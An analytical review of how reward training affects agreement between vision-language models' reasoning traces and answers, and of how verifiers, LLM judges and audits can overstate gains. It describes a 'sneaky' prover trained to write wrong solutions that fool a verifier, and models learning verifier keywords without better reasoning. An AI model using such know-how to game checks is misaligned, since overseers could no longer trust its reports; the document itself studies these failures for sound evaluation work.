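$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, a false trace that precedes a correct answer becomes more likely, and a sound trace that precedes a wrong answer becomes less likely.

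Maaz and colleagues measured how often a video model's reasoning trace agreed with its answer at each stage of training. They first trained the model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to imitate about 10,000 traces written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,800 more questions. Across 11 sets of video questions, rewarding correct answers raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 52.3%, but the share of correct answers whose trace agreed with them fell from 96.8% to 76.8%. As a result, the share of all answers that were both correct and consistent with their trace fell from about 47% to about 40%.

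Huang and colleagues found a smaller effect in image mathematics. On MathVista, GRPO raised accuracy from 68.0% to 70.4% and lowered agreement, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, from 85.2% to 81.3%. Human experts who checked 50 of the outputs saw a similar drop, from 88% to 82%, but that is only three outputs. On MMVU, agreement and accuracy both fell slightly.

Cao and colleagues collected about 719,000 outputs from the early, middle and late training of four models and had GPT-5 compare each trace with its answer. Disagreement between the two persisted throughout training and often grew. It was more common in mathematics and puzzles than in questions about what a picture shows. When trace and answer disagreed, the answer was correct more often than the trace's conclusion.

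### Rewards that preserved accuracy

Huang and colleagues propose ACRE, which tests whether a trace still leads to the same answer when the options are reordered. The model writes a trace and an answer, a program shuffles the options, and the model answers again from the same trace. In addition to the usual reward, the output earns 1 if both answers are correct, 0.9 if only one is, 0.3 if the model gives the same wrong answer twice, and 0 otherwise.

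Compared with ordinary GRPO, ACRE raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on three video collections and by 1.5 points on two mathematics collections. It also raised agreement from 81.3% to 87.5% on MathVista and from 79.7% to 82.8% on MMVU. But most of the video gain comes from MMVU, where accuracy rose by 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 and 1.5 on the other two. The researchers also chose the reward values based on results on MMVU. Accuracy there was 65.6% with the chosen values and between 62.9% and 64.5% with the others, all above ordinary GRPO's 60.8%.

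The shuffling test also measures consistency, and its results can contradict the judge's. On MMVU, GRPO raised the share of answers that survived shuffling from 31.4% to 49.8%, even though judged agreement fell. ACRE raised it further, to 74.6%. Huang and colleagues explain that traces learned by imitation often end with phrases such as "thus the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, C is a different option, so a model that follows such a trace and picks C again fails the test. ACRE may therefore partly teach the model to name an option's content instead of its letter.

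CORA directly rewards agreement between a model's reasoning trace and its answer. Cao and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small text classifier, on GPT-5's labels for whether the two agree. The classifier takes the question, trace and answer as input, and CORA uses its estimated probability of agreement as a reward. The classifier matched GPT-5 in 87% of test cases but missed about a quarter of the disagreements in mathematics.

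Across four models and five datasets, CORA had higher accuracy than answer-only training in 15 of the 20 comparisons and less disagreement between trace and answer in 17. On PuzzleVQA, the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's outputs that were correct with an agreeing trace rose from 62.55% to 73.55%, while the share that were correct with a disagreeing trace fell from 12.90% to 2.85%. Accuracy rose by only about 1 point, so the change was mostly in the traces. The share of wrong answers with an agreeing trace also rose slightly, from 20.95% to 22.65%.

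Two of CORA's larger gains in accuracy probably have little to do with agreement. The smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, gained 12 points on PuzzleVQA although 99.9% of its traces still disagreed with the answers. On MathVision, a collection of competition problems with pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 13.0% to 17.0%, but its baseline was unusually weak, since the 3-billion-parameter version scored 19.0% without CORA.

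The published disagreement figures for that baseline also conflict, with 15.8% in one table and 60.7% in another. Both could be correct if the lower figure excludes outputs with no usable trace or answer. In that case, more than half of the baseline's outputs would have been unusable, and CORA may have gained accuracy mainly by producing more usable outputs.

The argument in a trace may remain poor even when the trace agrees better with the answer. One of CORA's examples asks whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. Before CORA, the model wrote that the trailer was closer and then picked the cone, the correct answer. After CORA, it concluded that the cone was closer because of its size and position, although it had just noted that the cone appeared smaller. The trace now agrees with the answer, but one of its two reasons, size, supports the trailer.

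*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" in a different sense, to mean that a model gives compatible answers to two equivalent questions about the same image. In the paper's example, a model says that a batter has hit the ball, but also that the ball is flying towards the batter. The paper's method, ConVLM, gives 1 point for a correct answer and half a point for an answer compatible with the one given to the other question. ConVLM doesn't check reasoning traces, so it can't show whether hidden inconsistency falls, but it does show how a reward for consistency alone can improve accuracy.

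Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered both questions correctly in 33.2% of pairs. Training with both rewards raised this to 64.4%, and training with the consistency reward alone raised it to 61.7%. A likely reason is that the model started out right more often than wrong. The published figures imply that it initially got about 62% of the individual questions right. Suppose a model answers each of two yes/no questions correctly 60% of the time, independently. A correct answer is then consistent with the other answer 60% of the time and a wrong one only 40%, so the consistency reward favours correct answers. If the model were right only 40% of the time, the same reward would favour wrong answers.

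The choice of training questions mattered more than the weight of the consistency reward. With questions from another source, both answers were correct in only 41.7% of pairs. Lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.3 gave 60.3%, but Jing and colleagues report no run without the consistency reward, so its effect is unknown. Their consistency measure counts two wrong answers as consistent. DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, one of the models they compared, was consistent on 62.1% of pairs but answered both questions correctly on only 4.4%.

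### When agreement costs accuracy

Maaz and colleagues found the opposite with one of their two ways of rewarding agreement. Both build on a reward for accurate timestamps. A language model extracts every timestamped claim from the trace, such as a performer doing a cartwheel at seven seconds. The reward is the share of these claims that match a claim in a reference trace in content and fall within two seconds of it.

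Video-R2 counts the timestamp reward only if the reasoning trace and the answer agree. A variant always counts it and rewards agreement separately. The values in the last column below are approximate because each is the product of the two averages before it.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers whose trace agrees | Correct with agreeing trace, share of all answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
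| Imitation only | 48.9% | 96.8% | 47% |
| GRPO, answer reward | 52.3% | 76.8% | 40% |
| GRPO, answer and timestamp rewards | 52.7% | 77.5% | 41% |
| Video-R2, timestamps count only with agreement | 53.0% | 81.6% | 43% |
| Variant with separate agreement reward | 49.3% | 98.4% | 49% |

The separate reward produced almost perfect agreement, but accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with Video-R2 and lower on all 11 collections. The condition in Video-R2 improved agreement much less but did not reduce accuracy.

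The likely reason is how much reward each design gives a wrong answer. The next table shows the reward for each kind of output, excluding points for format and length. It assumes a timestamp score of 0.5 and weights the separate agreement reward the same as the others. For ACRE, "agrees" means the answer stays the same after shuffling.

| Output | ACRE | Video-R2 | Separate agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
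| Correct, agrees | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Correct, disagrees | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, agrees | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, disagrees | 0 or 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the separate reward, a wrong answer that follows its trace gets the same reward as a correct answer that contradicts its trace, and matching the trace is usually easier than solving the problem. In Video-R2, agreement raises the reward only by the timestamp score that depends on it. In ACRE, an output whose first answer is correct always gets a higher reward than one whose first answer is wrong.

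Cao and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they added the agreement reward to the answer reward. Suppose all four outputs in a group are correct and have agreement scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The answer reward is the same for all four, so agreement alone determines the advantages, and the last output gets an advantage of −1.73. A single wrong answer among four would get the same penalty if the reward depended only on answers. The problem is worse when all four answers are wrong, because training then only makes the model better at supporting its wrong answers.

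CORA avoids this by calculating the two advantages separately and then combining them:

$$A_i = \alpha A_i^{\mathrm{task}} + \beta A_i^{\mathrm{agreement}}$$

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, or 0.05 for spatial questions, so the penalty of −1.73 shrinks to −0.87, or −0.09 for spatial questions. CORA also reduces the agreement reward over time on some tasks, but this has almost no effect until the reward stops, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction.

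| Questions | Answer reward only: correct / disagreement | Rewards added: correct / disagreement | CORA: correct / disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 77.8% / 8.1% | 76.1% / 1.2% | 78.2% / 7.4% |
| MathVision | 13.0% / 15.8% | 14.1% / 10.6% | 17.0% / 8.3% |
| MathVista | 67.9% / 9.9% | 68.1% / 0.5% | 69.3% / 6.5% |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1% / 16.3% | 75.3% / 0.6% | 76.6% / 3.4% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3% / 12.5% | 30.8% / 3.3% | 31.8% / 2.5% |

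Adding the rewards nearly eliminated disagreement on three collections, but accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with CORA on all five. On three of the five, accuracy was also lower than with no agreement reward.

The effect on accuracy also depends on which judge supplies the reward. When Cao and colleagues replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini on CVBench, disagreement between trace and answer fell further, but accuracy dropped by 2.9 points. The extra agreement came from wrong answers, since wrong answers with an agreeing trace rose from 18.95% to 22.14% of outputs, while correct answers with an agreeing trace fell slightly.

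Whether this is a bad trade depends on how people use the outputs. Video-R2 would be the better choice for someone who reads only the answers, but someone who rejects every output whose trace disagrees with the answer would get more correct answers from the variant with the separate reward, about 49 per 100 questions instead of 43. That comparison relies on a single language model, which Maaz and colleagues used both to reward agreement and to measure it.

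### The legibility tax

A trace can agree with its answer and still be too hard for a reader to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem at OpenAI, using school mathematics, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely for correct answers. It became highly accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

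The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, together with a much smaller verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions, including those from provers in earlier rounds. The prover then plays two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it tries to write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. Training on the sneaky solutions teaches the next verifier to detect subtler errors.

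By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's. The prover was considerably more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Some of the accuracy loss may come from the training method. If a solution's verifier score is above its group's average by an amount $V'$, the helpful prover's reward is $V'$ for a correct solution and $-V'$ for a wrong one. Any solution at or below the average gets −1, even if it is correct, while a wrong solution with a $V'$ of 0.5 gets only −0.5. The researchers put convincingness first because training worked less well with a reward that put correctness first.

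The two roles also share one set of weights, so practice at writing wrong solutions may weaken the helpful prover. Its accuracy declined towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues name the shared weights as a possible cause. Training worked when the verifier had used a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to check.

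### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding this loss of accuracy by separating the model's reasoning from its proof that the answer is correct. A method from February 2026 applies this idea by splitting the work between a solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which writes a checkable version of the solution. The solver can then reason in whatever way is most accurate, because only the translator has to write for a reader.

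If the translator must keep the solver's answer, accuracy can't fall. The translator can replace a trace that disagrees with the answer with one that agrees, but it can do this for wrong answers as well as correct ones. It therefore needs a verifier that checks the argument as well as the match with the answer. A wrong answer should then be hard to justify, and a failed translation could warn that the answer may be wrong. The translated trace may not show how the solver found the answer, but for an audit it only has to be true and support the answer.

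Another option is to reward correct steps instead of agreement. Verifiable process supervision, studied in work from May 2026, does this for intermediate steps that a program can check. It could penalize the false direction in the block trace, which a reward for agreement would miss.

The timestamp reward in Video-R2 is a limited example because it checks individual claims against a reference. It raised accuracy by 0.4 points and agreement by 0.7 without any condition on agreement. Wang and colleagues' rewards for sound derivations raised average accuracy more, though one of their models did much worse on one test. Rewarding better reasoning therefore need not lower average accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on particular tasks.

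### The effect of asking for a trace

The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the baseline, because asking for a trace changes accuracy even before training. In Bourigault's stress test, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by more than 40 points (73.2% against 31.4%) depending on whether the prompt asked for a trace. This difference is far larger than any change from the consistency rewards above. Comparing a tuned model that writes traces with an untuned one that only answers would therefore mix the effect of training with that of the prompt.

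Maaz and colleagues report both baselines. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.9% when it answered directly and 47.3% when it had to write its reasoning first. Video-R2's 53.0% is thus a gain of 5.7 points over the same model with a trace, but only 1.1 over direct answers. The result also varies with the type of question:

| Questions | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, with trace | Video-R2, with trace |
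|---|---|---|---|
| Five general video collections | 67.5% | 59.6% | 66.7% |
| Six collections that require more reasoning | 38.9% | 37.0% | 41.6% |

On the general collections, Video-R2's full training did not quite make up for the accuracy lost by asking for a trace. On the reasoning collections, Video-R2 was more accurate than the untrained model, whether or not that model was asked for a trace. Bourigault's comparison uses traces both before and after tuning, so it measures the effect of tuning but not how asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B for a trace affects its accuracy.

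## Whether the gains exist outside the verifier

An answer key shows whether tuning changed a model's accuracy, but no such key exists for its traces. Bourigault reports that HIR fell from 42% to 25%, which means that one verifier rejected a smaller share of the traces behind correct answers. The tuned model may describe the physics better, but it may also make errors that the verifier misses, or phrase correct statements in words that the verifier recognises more easily.

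### The verifier's part in its own test

Because the same verifier reranks the traces and measures their validity, the measured rate of invalid traces can fall much further than the true rate. Suppose 43% of a model's traces are invalid, and the verifier catches 78% of these and wrongly rejects 15% of the valid ones. It then rejects 42% of single traces. If the model instead writes two independent traces per question, and the reranker keeps one that passes whenever possible, the measured rate drops to 18% (0.42²), the share of questions for which both traces fail. The true rate drops only to 28%. The measured rate understates it because the verifier catches only 51% of the invalid traces left after selection, although its rules haven't changed. Bourigault's samples tend to repeat each other's errors, which makes the distortion smaller but doesn't change its direction.

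Preference tuning is less directly circular, because the verifier doesn't label the training pairs and training doesn't directly push up its score. But the generator and the verifier use the same nine error categories, and several of the changes correspond closely to a rule:

| Change in the training pairs | Matching rule in the verifier |
|---|---|
| Reverses a force or a predicted effect | The directions of force, effect and result must agree |
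| Replaces a relation, e.g. "contact" with "separated" | Two objects can't stand in contradictory relations |
| Inserts a law from another type of problem | The law must contain words expected for this type |
| Swaps the initial and resulting states | The initial state must not contain phrases such as "final state" |
| Changes the answer and leaves the trace alone | The answer must fit the values in the trace |

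If the generator creates a training pair by replacing Newton's second law with a law about circuits, for example, training on that pair makes the words the verifier expects more likely. A model that calls the rule for a block on a slope "gravity along the ramp" would fail the keyword check. After training, it may write "Newton's second law" and pass, even though its predictions are the same.

The reference traces also suit the verifier unusually well. All 200 pass its checks on the change and on agreement with the answer, and it never abstains on them. The verifier should therefore raise fewer false alarms as a tuned model's wording gets closer to that of these traces.

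One rule checks equations for "perturbation markers". Bourigault doesn't define these, but they are presumably text that the generator leaves when it alters an equation. A model wouldn't normally write such text, so the rule should hardly affect HIR. But it could make the verifier better at detecting altered copies than at detecting errors in general.

### What the study checks by other means

The human audit is the main safeguard, but it covers only outputs from before the interventions. Bourigault's protocol divides the sample equally among the seven evaluated models, or about 50 traces each after excluding the 50 reference traces. It mentions no outputs from reranking or from the tuned model. The recall of 0.78 is therefore an average over the seven models' ordinary traces, and the preprint doesn't report recall separately even for the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

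According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, a verifier can agree with people on ordinary outputs and still fail on the outputs that training makes more common. The survey adds that nobody has yet measured this for robots.

Bourigault identifies the risk of tuning models to the verifier's quirks and offers several other tests for it. The test with held-out perturbations is the best because the verifier plays no part in scoring it. But it measures only which trace the model prefers, not what the model writes.

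The test on natural errors is not fully independent of the verifier, because its invalid traces are those that the verifier flagged. An error that the verifier always misses can't appear in the test. If tuning had replaced errors the verifier catches with errors it misses, the model could still score 71%.

The external results cover only the seven original models. Their ranking by trace validity is similar on synthetic diagrams and external questions, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for physics and 0.82 for science, where 1 would mean the same order. But the same verifier produced both rankings, so a bias for or against a particular model's style would appear in both.

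### Correcting for the verifier's errors

The formula used earlier to correct a measured HIR is $\hat t = (m-f)/(R-f)$, where $m$ is the measured rate, $R$ the verifier's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

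The formula assumes that the verifier flags invalid traces more often than valid ones, that the human labels are right, and that $R$ and $f$ are the same for the new outputs as for the audited ones. The share of invalid traces can differ between the two sets, so the formula can be used to compare a model before and after training if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

The verifier has a recall of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15, so the measured rates of 42% and 25% correspond to true rates of about 43% and 16%. If the verifier's error rates stayed the same, the true drop is about 27 points, compared with 17 measured, and Bourigault has understated the improvement.

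The correction also makes the uncertainty larger. Let $n$ be the number of correct answers, and $n_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{val}}$ the numbers of invalid and valid traces in the audit. Leaving out a small-sample adjustment, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat t) = \frac{1}{(R-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \hat t^{\,2}\,\frac{R(1-R)}{n_{\mathrm{inv}}} + (1-\hat t)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_{\mathrm{val}}}\right]$$

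With 103 correct answers before tuning, 107 after, and an audit of 200 traces of each kind, the estimated true rates are 43% and 16%, with margins of error of about 16 and 15 points. The 27-point drop has a margin of about 20 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the small number of correct answers, so a larger audit of the same outputs would barely reduce it.

The correction does not work for reranked outputs. In the two-sample example, the formula adjusts the measured rate from 18% to 4%, but the true rate is 28%. Selecting outputs with the verifier changes its recall on them, so recall measured on ordinary traces no longer applies.

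### How much decline would explain the result

Unlike selection, tuning doesn't automatically lower the verifier's recall, but it could have done so here. The table shows three ways the measured rate could have fallen to 25%, with figures per 100 correct answers and a false-alarm rate of 0.15 in each case.

| | Invalid traces | Caught by the verifier | Missed | Valid traces wrongly rejected | Recall |
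|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 43.0 | 33.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 0.78 |
| After, if recall stayed the same | 16.1 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| After, if tuning removed only errors the verifier catches | 23.0 | 13.6 | 9.5 | 11.4 | 0.59 |
| After, if tuning only made errors harder to detect | 43.0 | 16.5 | 26.5 | 8.5 | 0.38 |

If recall on the tuned model's errors had fallen from 0.78 to about 0.38, the true rate would not have changed. A recall of 0.49 would cut the true improvement in half, to 13 points.

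A smaller drop in recall could explain the whole result if the tuned model's wording also reduced false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, for example, recall would only have to fall to 0.52. But fewer false alarms can't explain the result alone. Even with none, the measured rate would still be 34% if the model made as many errors as before and the verifier caught the usual 78% of them.

A recall of 0.38 is plausible, since the rules caught only 17% of held-out perturbations in traces from Claude Opus. But for recall to fall that far, the model would have had to replace errors that the verifier catches with errors that it misses in about 17 of every 100 correct answers, and the training pairs penalise particular errors without rewarding others. A drop to about 0.59 seems more likely, because the pairs target many of the errors that the rules can detect. The true rate would then still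 have fallen by 20 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge can rank two models in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. On biology questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

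The judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen, with a difference between recall and false-alarm rate, $R-f$, of 0.09 versus 0.38. The correction divides by this difference, so a low value magnifies any mismatch. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

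Bourigault's verifier has an estimated $R-f$ of 0.63, which makes the correction far more stable than in the biology case. But the original and tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B are also different models. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, along with the difference between those rates and its confidence interval. For the tuned model, this requires a new human audit.

### Why a verifier can look worse when the model improves

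Such an audit can itself mislead. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) analyses this problem for outputs that must meet two requirements, $F$ and $M$. In one experiment, a model answers GSM8K problems. $F$ requires the final answer to appear in a box, and $M$ requires it to be correct. A separate scorer judges each requirement.

Suppose developers monitor the format scorer by running it on fresh outputs and calculating how often a fully successful output gets a higher score than a failed one. This audit score, $A$, is an AUROC, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing. A failed output either lacks the box, or has the box but a wrong answer. If $q$ is the share of failures that have the box, then

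$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\mathrm{own}} + q\,A_{\mathrm{cross}}$$

$A_{\mathrm{own}}$ compares successes with outputs that lack the box, which is the difference the format scorer is meant to detect. $A_{\mathrm{cross}}$ compares successes with boxed wrong answers, and the format scorer cannot distinguish the two. A perfect format scorer has an $A_{\mathrm{own}}$ of 1 and an $A_{\mathrm{cross}}$ of 0.5, so its audit score is $1 - q/2$. As the model learns to use the box, nearly all remaining failures are boxed wrong answers, so $q$ approaches 1 and even a perfect scorer's audit score approaches 0.5.

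Cieślak and Łubiński observed this after preference training. In the table, success means a correct answer in a box.

| GSM8K, 500 test problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs that succeed | 30.2% | 64.7% |
| Single outputs with a box | 42% | 98% |
| Failures that have the box ($q$) | 16% | 96% |
| Audit score of the format scorer ($A$) | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| Format scorer on outputs that lack the box ($A_{\mathrm{own}}$) | 0.997 | 0.995 |
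| Problems with at least one success in 16 outputs | 87.2% | 93.3% |
| Success of the output selected from 16 | 73.4% | 67.3% |

The audit score dropped almost to chance, but the scorer detected a missing box as well as before. The score also no longer gave any information about that ability. Because each of the two AUROCs must lie between 0 and 1, $A_{\mathrm{own}}$ can't be lower than $(A-q)/(1-q)$. This lower bound was about 0.90 before training. After training it was far below zero, so the audit score was compatible with any value of $A_{\mathrm{own}}$.

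Selection became less useful for a related reason. The selector added the two scores together, and at first much of its benefit came from the format score, since choosing by the correctness score alone gave a success rate of only 57.6%. After training, almost every output had the box, and the correctness scorer's audit score had fallen from 0.755 to 0.690. Selecting from 16 outputs then improved on a single output by less than 3 points, compared with 43 before training.

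The same could happen if someone reranked the outputs of Bourigault's tuned model. If tuning had removed the errors that the rules catch, the rules would provide little basis for choosing between outputs.

Recall can also fall when the model improves. In the scenario where tuning removes only errors that the verifier catches, recall falls from 0.78 to 0.59 because more of the remaining errors are of types the verifier often misses. The rules and their success rate on each type of error do not change. An audit that reported only overall recall would therefore make the verifier look worse.

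### Retraining on errors that have become rare

A low audit score may lead developers to retrain the scorer on the model's latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested the effects of such retraining with Llama and Phi models that proposed ways to process heart recordings. A scorer checked whether each proposal fit a device's limits on delay, computation and memory. After preference training, violations were so rare that no usable set of Llama outputs contained one to compare with a success. The same was true of 64% to 72% of the Phi sets.

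The researchers then retrained two kinds of scorer, a neural network and a set of decision trees. The table gives the AUROC for recognising violations in outputs from the original models.

| Scorer | Neural network (Llama / Phi) | Decision trees (Llama / Phi) |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Retrained to predict overall success | 0.883 / 0.908 | 0.567 / 0.519 |
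| Retrained to predict violations | 0.999 / 0.994 | 0.765 / 1.000 |
| Retrained to predict violations, with old outputs added | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Retraining on overall success harmed the scorers most because it taught each one to predict something other than its own requirement. Retraining on the correct labels helped, but the tree-based scorer for Llama still lost much of its ability because its new data contained too few violations. Using the scorers retrained on overall success to screen 16 candidates raised violations by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points and lowered the success rate by 2 to 6.

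The proposed fix is to test each scorer on outputs that fail the requirement it checks, and to keep such outputs in the training data after the model has stopped producing them. At a $q$ of 0.96, someone would have to label about 2,500 new failed outputs to find 100 that lack the box, so reusing failures from earlier versions of the model takes less work.

Bourigault didn't retrain the verifier, so this damage can't have affected the published results. If someone retrained it, the 3,200 altered traces could serve as a permanent stock of failures, though they contain only errors that a program inserted. The evidence for harm is also limited to small scorers on one benchmark. Cieślak and Łubiński didn't retrain a verifier as large as a language model, and one of their six registered predictions failed because retraining didn't reliably raise the audit score.

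### Why a second LLM judge is weak evidence

A cheap way to check the tuned model is to have another language model judge its traces. This works only if the new judge makes different mistakes from the first verifier, but language models tend to make the same ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how much information a panel of judges provides. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, they are worth about

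$$k_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges, which were worth 3.51 independent ones. Using other model families, prompt styles or training seeds didn't eliminate the shared errors.

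If two judges each missed 22% of invalid traces, about 5% of invalid traces would get past both if their errors were independent, and about 12% if their errors had a correlation of 0.39. The 12% figure is only an illustration because the correlation comes from a different task.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, link shared errors to lenient judging. They had 18 models from six families answer the same questions and counted how often each pair failed together. Any two models will both fail some hard questions, so the researchers subtracted the rate expected from difficulty alone and gave easy questions more weight. For example, if two models each fail an easy question 10% of the time, both would fail it 1% of the time by chance, and a higher rate suggests a shared weakness.

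Three of the models then judged answers to other questions. A judge's approvals of a model's answers tended to be wrong more often when the judge's failures overlapped more with that model's. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.51 on MMLU-Pro and 0.44 on the math problem set MATH-500. Kuai and colleagues don't claim to know what causes it.

They also tried giving less weight to judges that shared errors with each other or with the model being judged. This raised accuracy from 84.7% with a majority vote to 88.2%, but weighting judges by accuracy alone had already reached 88.1%, so accounting for shared errors helped little.

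A separate judge is still better for checking the gains than the verifier that selected the traces. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares 12 verifiers used in training with three separate "golden" ones, but its sensitivity calculations don't account for correlated grading errors. If all the judges miss the same kinds of errors, training can shift the model's errors toward those kinds without any of the scores showing a problem.

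### A test that would settle the question

The decisive measurement is a human audit of outputs from before and after each intervention. The same questions should produce five sets of traces, each of which isolates one possible cause:

| Set of traces | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Original model, one trace at temperature 0 | The starting point |
| Random choice among eight samples at temperature 0.7 | The effect of the higher temperature |
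| Verifier's choice among the same eight samples | The effect of selection |
| Model tuned on minimal pairs | The effect of preference tuning |
| Model fine-tuned on the valid traces alone | The effect of imitation without deliberate errors |

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) uses a similar design on GSM8K. For each of 512 questions, every verifier chooses from the same 32 samples, and the results include no selection and perfect selection for comparison. The study also trains a small model on rewards from imperfect verifiers, then grades it against the true answers. When 10% of the verdicts were flipped at random, the improvement was 91% as large as without flipping in one run and 106% as large in the other. Random errors in a verifier may therefore do little harm, which makes it more important to look for systematic ones.

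Annotators should see the traces in random order, without the verifier's verdict or the model's name. The tuned model's phrasing might still identify it, so the organisers could check by asking the annotators afterwards to guess the source of each trace. The sample should be random within each set, unlike the sample in Bourigault's audit, which favoured errors the verifier had already caught.

The organisers should also insert known errors into copies of traces that people have already marked as valid, making the same changes to traces from the original and tuned models. Running the verifier on these copies would show whether its recall depends on which model wrote the trace. Having the annotators review them would show how many errors people miss. But inserted errors can't replace natural ones, so the annotators' verdicts on unaltered traces remain the main result.

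A new verifier, unused in selection and training, could extend the audit to more outputs. The best candidate is a program that simulates each synthetic scene from its stored values and compares every field of the trace with the result. It would share neither the keyword lists of the old rules nor the habits of a language model. Its verdicts could then refine the human estimate through a method that Fiedler found more reliable than the shared correction:

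$$\hat t = \bar y + \lambda\left(\hat m_{\mathrm{other}} - \hat m_{\mathrm{labelled}}\right)$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of traces that people reject in the labelled sample, and the two values of $\hat m$ are the shares that the program rejects in the unlabelled outputs and in that sample. The weight $\lambda$ is small when the program predicts human verdicts poorly. Suppose people reject 20% of the tuned model's labelled traces, while the program rejects 27% of the labelled traces and 25% of the unlabelled ones. With a $\lambda$ of 0.6, the estimate is 18.8%. Each model needs its own labelled sample, so the method doesn't assume that the program's error rates are the same for both models.

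To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of traces people reject from 43% to 16%, the audit would need about 40 correct answers per set. Detecting half that drop would take about 200 per set, or some 480 new questions at the model's accuracy. With five sets, people would have to label 1,000 traces, two and a half times as many as in Bourigault's audit. If they rejected about 43% of the tuned model's traces, the measured gain would be an artefact of the verifier. A rate near 23% would suggest that the model had learned to avoid mainly the errors the verifier catches, and a rate near 16% would suggest that it had learned to avoid other errors too.
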